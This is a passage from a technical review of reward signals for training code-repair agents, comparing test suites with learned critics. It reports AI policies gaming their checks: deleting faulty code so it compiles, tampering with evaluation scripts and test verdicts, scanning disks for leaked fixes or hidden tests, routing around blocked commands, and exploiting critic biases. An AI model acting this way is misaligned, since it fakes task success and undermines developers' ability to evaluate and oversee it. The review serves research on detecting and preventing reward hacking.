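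Shi and colleagues used the judge to evaluate patches, not to train a policy. Training would require far more rubrics. Two developers reviewed each of the 50 draft rubrics, and doing the same for the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym would mean reviewing nearly 50 times as many. They also did not test the judge against a policy that was learning which wrong patches the judge accepts.

### When a critic helps

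Whether a critic helps with unusual repairs depends mostly on the tests it would replace or supplement. Suppose that a narrow test suite accepts 60% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones, while a good behavioural suite accepts every correct patch and the same 10% of wrong ones. Suppose also that a critic accepts 93% of correct patches and 31% of wrong ones, the rates implied by Google's figures. If the critic and the tests make independent errors, the factor b − a is:

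| Reward | With narrow tests | With good behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Critic alone | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both must accept the patch | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Either may accept the patch | 0.59 | 0.62 |

With narrow tests, the critic alone gives a stronger signal than the tests or either combination. Requiring both to accept a patch still wrongly rejects patch B when a test requires `.get`. Requiring only one to accept it lets B through, but also lets through every wrong patch that the critic accepts. The exact ranking depends on the assumed rates, and a stricter critic would make requiring only one more attractive.

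Good behavioural tests already accept every valid patch, so the critic can't add any that they missed. Requiring its approval as well leaves the factor at 0.90, because the valid patches it wrongly rejects cancel out the wrong ones it catches. Replacing the tests with the critic loses almost a third of the signal. A critic could still be useful if the tests were too lenient. If they accepted 30% of wrong patches instead of 10%, requiring both would raise the factor from 0.70 to 0.84 by catching wrong patches, rather than by recognising unusual correct ones.

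The case for critics is therefore strongest when a bug has no tests, or when its tests reject valid repairs and cannot easily be corrected. There is also a case for using a critic instead of text similarity, although the small differences in *Nemotron-Cascade* suggest that the practical gain may be modest. A critic trained on the results of narrow tests is a less promising replacement for them, because it can learn to reject the same valid repairs.

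When people can correct a narrow test, that is usually better than relying on a critic. In the timeout example, replacing the check for `.get` with a check that the result is 30 makes the test accept A and B and reject C in every later rollout. A critic would have to reach the same verdict each time. Models can help find the tests that need correcting, as they did in *SWE-ABS*, but they missed 53 suites there, so people still need to read the tests.

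## How models cheat tests and other fixed rules

Narrow tests reject good patches, but tests can also accept bad ones. Sometimes an agent tries to fix the bug but writes a patch with a fault that no test checks for. In other cases, the agent has learned what the tests miss and exploits it. Both inflate the agent's score in an evaluation. In training, rewarding an accidental pass makes the agent more likely to write a similar patch on later attempts, and it can come to do so regularly.

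### Wrong patches that pass by accident

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines the 877 test-passing patches that three coding agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The agents never saw the tests, so they could not deliberately exploit the gaps in them.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed. They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that give different results for a patch and the developers' fix. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not judge the other 51 because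 neither the issue nor the project specified the correct behaviour.

From these counts they estimate that about 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' resolve rates by a little over 6 points (the paper gives both 6.2 and 6.4). The estimate treats every unsettled patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share would be roughly 31%. The stricter tests of *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.8% of the patches from a later set of agents, which is between those two shares.

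Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug and broke something else. In the mathematics library SymPy, for example, creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the faulty check. One agent's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would then accept a point that had an imaginary coordinate. Rewarding this patch would teach a policy to remove error messages by disabling checks. Xiaomi's policies learned to do much the same in the trial runs without a model grader.

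### A policy that learns to delete code

Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, show how much a model can cheat when the rule is very weak. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to repair C++ programs that do not compile. A compiler checked each repair, and a much larger language model classified it as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive change or a failure. In the main run, a repair judged genuine earned 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it compiled. All other repairs earned nothing.

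They then varied how much of the maximum reward of 1 came from the judge:

| Judge's part of the reward | Repairs that compiled | Genuine fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| 0 | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| 0.5 (main run) | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| 0.9 | 81.1% | 69.4% |

When the compiler was the only source of reward, nearly every program compiled but almost none still worked as intended. The model got 96% of its successful compilations by deleting the offending code. Before training, it had genuinely fixed about half of the programs, so this reward destroyed an ability it already had. Deleting code almost always made the program compile and earned the reward, so such a small model could cheat without planning to.

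The run at 0.1 is odd, since it left the model worse at writing code that compiles than before training. Sun and colleagues don't explain this, and an unstable run seems as likely a cause as the weight. The run at 0 also differs from the others in more than its weight. Under the published formula, a repair earns the compilation bonus only if the judge calls it genuine, so that run must have dropped this condition. The condition may matter more than the size of the weight, because weights of 0.5 and 0.9 gave nearly the same results.

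The judge that supplied the reward also counted the genuine fixes. In the run at 0, the judge did not contribute to the reward, so training did not reward the policy for misleading it, and the collapse is unlikely to be an artefact. The 70.8% is less certain. On 100 repairs that five experts had also classified, the judge's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.602, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.592. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one expert, though the experts often disagreed.

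### Shortcuts in whole repositories

An agent that works in a real project has many more ways to obtain a pass. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team ran an automated review of training rollouts by one of its own models, Qwen-Turbo. The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. The review still found seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The correlation in the last column runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when rollouts with the behaviour passed more often than the rest:

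| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | – | 59.99% | – |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −0.112 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −0.036 |
| Writing the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −0.023 |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% | −0.113 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +0.010 |
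| Retrieving a published solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +0.054 |
| Tampering with the tests' verdicts | 3.69% | 47.29% | −0.051 |

The Qwen Team concludes that cleaning the environments removed much of the benefit of the shortcuts inside them, but not the benefit of retrieving a solution from outside. However, the pass rates may understate how much shortcuts help. If a policy uses a shortcut mainly on hard bugs, the shortcut can help even though attempts that use it pass less often than average. For the same reason, the 12-point advantage of retrieving a solution may be an underestimate. Retrieval has only a small correlation with passing because it was rare, accounting for about 5% of all passes.

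A rare behaviour that earns this much reward is likely to spread during training. The team therefore added a monitor that checks the record of each rollout, including its commands, network access and edited files, against a list of suspicious patterns. If it finds a match, the part of the rollout that used the shortcut receives a penalty. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new rollouts and adds any recurring trick to the list.

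The next table compares Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one that did not trigger the monitor. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes by shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
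| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

With the monitor, clean passes rose by 20 points on average, while the overall pass rate fell by almost 8 points. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have kept the model that cheated. The overall rate could also be misleading during training, because without the monitor it could hold up late in training while clean passes dropped sharply.

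The same monitor was used to shape the training and to measure the results. If the policy had learned to avoid the monitor's listed patterns and use an unlisted shortcut instead, those passes would count as clean. The monitor could also flag an honest repair, because an agent may trigger it with a search that finds nothing and then fix the bug itself. The new policy still passed 61% of the time overall, a figure that does not depend on the monitor, but someone would need to review the clean passes independently to establish how much of that was honest repair.

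### Looking for the published fix

Repair tasks mostly come from public projects, so a correct answer usually exists somewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* describes agents finding it in a newer release of the same package, in the project's current source code or in the discussion of the original fix. Some task environments also contained traces of the fix in logs, caches and compiled files, left over from building the project with the reference patch applied.

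Xiaomi removed these traces, deleted later commits, blocked the network and told the policy not to retrieve existing solutions. It then had a separate agent search for remaining leaks. The agent found many that had never come up in training, and more after further clean-ups, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found none. During training, a model grader also set an attempt's reward to zero if it confirmed that the attempt relied on a leaked answer.

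The share of confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout training, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean up to 500 cases per step. The rate comes from the company and counts only cases its audits confirmed. In a well-sealed environment, an agent can also search for the fix and fail, leaving no leaked answer to confirm, so a low rate may reflect the environments more than the policy.

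Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked at attempts to cheat instead of successes. He gave nine models 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The models could read the code and propose a fix but could not change anything or reach the network. The repositories held no later commits, so there was no answer to find, yet Gui recorded attempts to find one on 18 of the 20 tasks. These included searching for later versions of the project, digging through the version-control system's internal storage, and scanning the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. A whole-disk scan on a developer's own computer could reach other projects and stored passwords.

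These models were clearly looking for the answer, and they often said so in their written reasoning. One worked out that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy of the repository. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the 18 tasks do not show how often it happens in ordinary work. He thinks the models learned it as a shortcut in training environments with leaks. That is plausible, but he tested finished models and did not vary their training, so the experiment cannot show where the habit came from.

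Xiaomi's smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, was among those that tried, despite the precautions in its training. Gui also cites a post by the testing company Vals.ai titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If that applies to the tasks used in training, it conflicts with Xiaomi's account of its clean-up.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception in Gui's test. Its only flagged action was listing the installed packages in a task about a build failure, which he regards as normal engineering. But when Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model audit 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, it found reward hacking. The difference may come from the tasks or the effort setting, but it suggests that a model that doesn't cheat in one sealed test may still cheat elsewhere.

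### What sealing the environment achieves

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested the effect of closing the network and of simply asking for honest work. They ran three open models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each, after removing later commits from the repositories. Half of the conditions added an instruction to build the solution independently from the files provided. Three language models then read each full trajectory and voted on whether the agent had tried a shortcut and whether it had worked. The ranges cover the three models:

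| Condition | Attempted a shortcut | Passed with a shortcut's help | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network open | 60.7–90.1% | 35.7–72.1% | 80.6–89.6% |
| Network closed | 58.7–91.0% | 15.2–26.3% | 71.2–76.9% |
| Network open, with instruction | 9.8–14.2% | 2.9–5.7% | 73.4–76.9% |
| Network closed, with instruction | 9.4–13.7% | 2.9–6.6% | 73.1–79.0% |

Closing the network reduced successful shortcuts but hardly changed how often the agents tried them, while the instruction reduced both. The instruction may work less well in training, where a policy that ignores it can still earn the reward. Ludwig and colleagues say that a prompt cannot replace a sealed environment.

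The figures also suggest that agents often look up fixes they could have written. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed 89.6% of its attempts with an open network, and a shortcut helped in 72.1% of all attempts. With the network closed and the instruction added, it still passed 79.0%. A policy that behaved this way in training would practise looking up fixes on bugs from which it could have learned to repair code.

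Developers have to block every way to cheat, because agents tend to try another when one is blocked. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that when the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, the team's agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

### Effects outside coding tasks

Learning to cheat on coding tasks may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic found that models which discovered reward hacks while training on Anthropic's own coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise that result and report a partial reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

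A later attempt, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no such spread in two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. It describes the institute's effect as inconsistent, with rates of roughly 4 to 12% in the best cases and large differences between training runs. Its tasks were probably less realistic than Anthropic's. Reward hacking can evidently spread to other behaviour, but the conditions for this are still unclear.

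### Which failures a critic could catch

A developer might hope that a learned critic would catch what the tests miss. That depends on the type of failure and on whether the critic sees only the patch or the whole trajectory:

| Failure | Visible in the patch? | Visible in the trajectory? | Prevented by sealing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the faulty code | yes | yes | no |
| Partial fix or wrong value | if the critic knows the intended behaviour | sometimes more clearly | no |
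| Changing the tests | if the patch includes the test files | yes | if the agent cannot reach the tests that count |
| Copying a published fix | no | yes | yes |
| Recalling a fix from memory | no | only if the model writes about it | no |

The judge in *CCrepairBench* worked because deleted code is easy to see. Patch C in the timeout example is harder for a critic to judge, since doing so requires knowing that the default should be 30. Changes to the tests hardly need a critic, because a script can restore the original test files before scoring the patch.

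Copying is different because the patch is correct. If a policy finds patch A in a newer release of the program and copies it, the patch passes every test, its similarity to the reference is 1.00, and a good critic should accept it. In the noise formula, z and the reward are both 1, so the reward is correct for this patch. The harm is that the policy learns to look up fixes, which is no use on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Neither stricter tests nor a more accurate critic of patches would help. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reaches a similar conclusion from a model developer's experience, that the process has to count as well as the outcome.

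A critic that reads the whole trajectory can detect the copying but may not penalise it. Pan and colleagues trained their critic on trajectories labelled by test results. A copied fix counts as a success in such data, so the critic would learn to score copying highly. A critic needs instructions or labels about conduct to penalise copying. The judges used by Ludwig and colleagues had such instructions, and on one model's trajectories they agreed with people 87.8% of the time about attempts and 82.3% about successes. Agreement was lower, at 77 to 89%, when the agent had been told to work independently. The judges were also the same three models being studied.

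Sealing the environment prevents copying without anyone having to judge it, but it cannot remove what a model remembers from its training data. Researchers disagree about whether writing code from a remembered fix is cheating. Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut, while Gui treats it as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model. A monitor can detect it only when the model mentions remembering the fix, and a penalty might just teach the model to stop mentioning it.

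Agents have much less to remember or find when a task has no published fix. Ludwig and colleagues also ran their test on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks. Without the added instruction, at most 7.7% of attempts on DeepSWE passed with the help of a shortcut, compared with up to 72.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The agents still tried a shortcut in 55.5 to 89.1% of their DeepSWE attempts.

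## How models exploit learned critics

A policy can exploit a learned critic just by writing more of whatever the critic overrates, whereas exploiting a test suite requires finding something the tests do not check. Training reinforces the overrated feature, so the policy does not need to plan the exploit. Suppose a critic scores patches with a long comment 0.2 too high. In a group of four equally bad patches, the one with the comment gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The policy therefore writes more comments, although none of them fixes a bug. A random error of the same size would favour a different patch each time, and its effects would mostly cancel out.

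To exploit a critic's error, the policy also has to produce outputs that trigger it. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the damage depended on how often the untrained policy produced the feature that fooled the checker and how much extra reward the feature earned. When the feature fooled the checker only half the time, the policy never learned to exploit it. A small but consistent bias can therefore be more dangerous than a large, erratic one. Every patch has a length, variable names and a style, so a policy can exploit a critic's biases about these features without first having to discover them.

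### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains too long against an imperfect critic. Its critics were reward models, which predict whether a person would prefer one answer to another. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. A policy then trained against one of the small models, while the large one measured the true quality of the policy's answers.

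The researchers expressed how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

true quality = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting policy has a quality of 0. The constant α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how fast the critic's errors eat into the gain. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope. The critic's own score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, and a critic's score of 1.2 × d, the curve looks like this:

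| Distance d | Critic's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 9.6 | −0.32 |

True quality peaks at d = 2.72. By d = 8, the policy is worse than it was before training, but a developer who watched only the critic's score would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues attribute this fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the critic's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the critic may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise alone would not produce the fall. If the critic's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still raise true quality on average, though more slowly than the score. If quality and noise varied equally, true quality would rise half as fast.

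Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point acted like stopping training early and did not raise the quality reached at a given distance from that point. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. It still matters for *BOOSTAPR*, which relies mainly on such a penalty to limit the critic's errors during training.

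### Newer tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and examined how much the critic's training data matters. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the scores that counted as true quality, and critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The questions came from a public chat service and included code and mathematics. Each critic picked the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192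 answers, and the team recorded the highest true quality its picks reached.

This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it would grow by only about 40% as comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest critic, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. According to the team's theory, the KL divergence that a critic can usefully support grows with the logarithm of its data. Doubling that divergence would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Adding more labels of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to make a critic safe for a longer training run.

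Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers without training a policy. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues measured whether code worked, so the position of the peak for a repair policy is unknown.

### What critics overrate in code

*The Verification Horizon*, published by the Qwen Team in June 2026, provides the most direct evidence of a policy gaming a code critic. It compares judges as rewards for a model that writes web pages in HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Static judges scored each page from its source code and fixed screenshots. Policies trained against them wrote ever longer CSS and JavaScript, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages.

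The team's alternative is an interactive judge that operates the page. One model reads the page's structure and a checklist of requirements, then writes a complete list of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. A browser carries out the actions and records the result. Another model scores frames from the recording, along with the source code, against the checklist. When this judge supplied the reward, the code stayed about the same length and the policy scored higher on test tasks. The team also used the judge to select training examples for a partly trained model, whose score rose from 78 to 84 on a benchmark graded by people rather than by the judge.

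These experiments concern web design, not repair. A bloated patch for a one-line bug is easier to spot than a bloated web page, and a simple length limit would catch it. But any critic that reads code without running it has the same weakness as the static judges. Length rules can also backfire, because withholding rewards from very short patches, as R4P's developers recommend, would reward a policy for padding a one-line fix.

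Before training, the static judges had ranked eight models across 671 tasks in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons, which ties may partly explain. Reinforcement learning depends on comparisons between individual attempts, so a judge can rank whole models well and still be a poor source of reward.

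Variable names can also bias a critic. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), language models judged Python programs whose variables had random names of different lengths. One-character names lowered the scores relative to the original programs. Names of two or more characters raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs, and the effect grew with length. Renaming the variables in patch C would not change its test results. The experiment used finished programs and did not train a policy, so it shows that the bias could be exploited but not that a policy would learn to do so. A script could standardise variable names before the critic reads a patch, but this would also hide badly chosen names.

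Confident explanations pose a similar problem for critics that score an attempt step by step. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) changed correct mathematics solutions into wrong ones and searched for edits that nevertheless raised the critic's score. Padding the solution with plausible checking steps worked in 44 cases when the overall score was the average over all steps, but only once when it was the score of the worst step.

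The difference arises because extra high-scoring steps raise the average score but not the lowest one. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.7. Adding four steps that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.8, but the lowest score is still 0.1. Taking the lowest score is an incomplete defence, because a policy could rewrite the weak step to look better. For code repair, the result suggests that a critic should not average its scores over a long trajectory, where an agent can add any number of harmless steps.

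### Rules and model verifiers in mathematics

Exploitation is easier to measure in mathematics than in code, because short final answers are easy to check independently. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compares rules with language models as ways to check a model's answer against the known one. The answers that the rules accepted were correct more than 99% of the time. But the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest collection, often because the answer was in an unexpected form. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated.

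The team therefore let a small language model review every answer that the rules had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each checker and recorded its best average score on six benchmarks:

| Checker during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 |

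Fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that the rules had rejected. But after about 450 training steps with this verifier as the reward, the policy's rewards jumped, while GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, found that the share of correct answers was falling steeply. Many of the answers that earned these rewards had no mathematical content.

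The policy did not exploit the off-the-shelf model during training. But when the researchers tested the model with deliberately meaningless or misleading answers, several kinds fooled it more than a fifth of the time. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find these flaws. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a stronger policy won't exploit the critic.

A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning was much more reliable. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers think a misleading answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, a weakness that a direct verdict avoids. R4P writes out its reasoning, so this result counts against its design. However, the evidence comes from one training run in mathematics, and judging a patch probably needs more reasoning than comparing two numbers.

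The advantage of a model verifier also depends on the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model verifier matters most when answers are hard to check, while rules and models probably work about equally well for numerical competition answers. Patches are usually hard to compare with a known answer, but repair tasks have tests, which fail differently from rules for mathematics. A rule that compares answers rarely accepts a wrong one, so designers add a model to accept correct answers that the rule rejects, and each wrong answer that fools the model earns a reward. A hybrid reward that requires patches to pass the tests first does not let the critic accept patches that fail them.

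### Updating the critic

The obvious response to a policy that has outgrown its critic is to train the critic again on the policy's latest work. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final quality rises by:

β × d × log k

In the invented example, a policy that moves to d = 4 against one critic reaches a quality of 1.23. If it instead moves one unit in each of four rounds, with a retrained critic each time, it reaches 4.00. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the gains from each round simply add up, neither of which the researchers tested. Retraining also does not reduce the part of the gain lost to random noise.

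Experiments show that updating a critic makes it harder to fool but does not remove every weakness. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned their critic on the misleading solutions they had found, then searched again. The number of successful edits fell from 44 to 1, but the new search covered the same five kinds of edit, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair tested within reinforcement learning. It cut the average number of wrong answers accepted per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that such answers had caused. A fresh search still found inputs that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

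In code repair, the best evidence that models exploit learned critics is the gain Cao and He saw when they trained their critic alongside the policy. R4P lacks this protection because its weights stay fixed while the policy trains.

It is not yet known whether comparing patches in groups, as R4P does, resists exploitation. Comparison cannot reveal a mistake that every patch in a group shares. As a trick spreads through the policy's output, more groups share the same mistake, so comparison protects less against it.

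Having several critics vote has limited benefit because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. Periodic access to a fully reliable checker is more useful, but it has to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments, using one every ten steps meant that training was delayed instead of stalling, but preventing a collapse required using one every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the ordinary checker.

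### Making the critic prove its objections

A critic can also support its judgement with evidence that someone else can check. The Qwen Team's interactive judge does this by running the page. Written records are another kind of evidence. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect vulnerabilities, a task related to repair. When a fixed rule rewarded the model for naming the right type of flaw, the model learned to call every program safe because that was the easiest way to be right. The team replaced the rule with a judge that compares the model's explanation with the published description of the vulnerability and the developers' notes on the fix. They also adjusted the rewards for the difficulty of each case, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the records alone.

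*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on an outside validator's check rather than the critic's opinion. For each program the policy writes, the critic proposes a test that it expects the program to fail, and the validator checks the program against that test. If the program fails a valid test, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these results, so the critic has to keep finding real faults as the policy improves.

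In the timeout example, a good critic would respond to patch C by proposing a configuration without the key. If the validator can run the reference patch, it gets 30 from A and B but 0 from C, so B passes despite its different wording and C fails. A long comment or a confident explanation does not change these results.

The experiments used short programming problems. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model and averaged nine scores from standard benchmarks:

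| Reward during training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Existing tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial critic with validator | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The adversarial critic scored higher than the other methods with 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. But it beat ordinary tests by less than one point, and the existing tests were noisy and incomplete, so better ones might have matched it.

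The fixed reward model did worst. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, the instruction-tuned model fell from 91.5% to 89.0%, a loss of four problems, while on another benchmark it rose from 82.8% to 86.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result to reward hacking, but the scores alone do not establish this, because an inaccurate reward could produce the same mixed results even if the model did not exploit it.

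A more telling experiment froze the adversarial critic and trained only the policy. Within three rounds, the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real fault dropped from 42.3% to 33.9%. When the critic kept training too, that share stayed above 39%. The final HumanEval scores again differed only slightly, at 92.1% against 93.3%, a gap of two problems.

On short biographies, a policy trained with the same method evaded a fixed critic by writing less. The share of correct facts was 82.5% with the fixed critic, slightly higher than the 81.7% with an adapting one. But the policy gave only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the adapting critic. A repair policy might similarly learn to make smaller, safer changes that the critic is less likely to flag, even if they leave part of the bug in place.

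Nobody seems to have tried this method on repairs to whole repositories. The validator needs a source of correct behaviour, and an unfixed bug has no reference patch to run. A bad validator would also undo the benefit. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in the biography task, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

Few studies have tested defences of this kind under real training conditions. Gupta and Joshi found only seven that tested a defence against exploitable errors within reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They also state that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet. The Qwen Team's training runs with a monitor for cheating are a clear exception, although they involved tests rather than critics.

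### Cheating a test and cheating a critic

A policy that cheats a test usually leaves evidence, such as a deleted block of code or a command that looks for a later version of the project. Someone still has to look for that evidence, because high overall pass rates can hide the cheating, as they did for the Qwen Team. A policy that cheats a critic may take no suspicious action, and its patches may only get gradually longer or better explained. The most reliable sign is a gap between the critic's scores and an independent measure, which is how the mathematics team caught their policy. For code repair, a developer can check for this gap by running tests on a sample of patches, but only for bugs that have tests.

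Rewording the same work and scoring it again is a partial substitute. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a critic of reasoning steps when the researchers rephrased its answers. A developer could rename the variables in a patch, reformat it and compare the critic's scores. A large difference in score would reveal a bias towards style, but the check would miss a critic that consistently accepts the wrong default in patch C.

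Tests are easier to repair than critics because an engineer can correct a single assertion. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, and another study in which stricter grading scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. Retraining a critic can remove one weakness and leave others that only a new search will find. However, one round of retraining changes how the critic judges every task, whereas each faulty test suite needs its own correction.

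Evidence conflicts on whether stronger policies exploit learned critics more. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the critic no more than one with 1.2 billion, and that true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. They tried only those two sizes and warned that more capable models might manipulate a critic in ways theirs could not. The mathematics team suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf verifier, which suggests that a stronger one might have. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a study in which the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger. That verifier had no reference answers, and the study did not involve reinforcement learning.

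Cheating on fixed rules can also increase. The same survey reports that on logic puzzles with an incomplete checker, models took shortcuts more often when they reasoned for longer or had more reinforcement learning. A more capable repair agent also has more ways to search for a published fix, but sealing the environment blocks many of them however capable the agent is. There is no similar safeguard for a critic that only reads the patch, so its errors seem more likely to become a problem as policies improve. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training repair policies of several sizes on the same bugs, some against tests and some against a critic.

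## Computing cost and the supply of training tasks

A developer might accept a critic that the policy can sometimes fool if it makes training much cheaper. Whether it does depends on three costs. A test reward requires building an environment for each task where the project's tests can run. Both kinds of reward require scoring every patch the policy writes. A critic must also be trained first, which takes data and computing time.

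### Preparing a task

Tests run only if the machine has the right version of the language, the right libraries and any other software the project needs, such as a compiler or a database. Two projects may need incompatible versions of the same library. A project's requirements also change over the years, so an environment that runs its current code may fail on an older commit. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Python projects have no universal setup procedure, so someone has to read each project's instructions and resolve the conflicts. Even with a language model's help, this takes about seven minutes of human work per issue, according to an estimate that Xu and colleagues cite.

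Coding agents can now do most of the work of building training tasks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Alibaba's Qwen Team that installs a project and writes a script to test the fix. The script must fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. When a script fails this check, the agent revises it and tries again, which raised the success rate on a separate set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%. Some scripts passed the check by searching the source files for the text of the fix instead of running the program, so a language model inspects each script and rejects those that do this.

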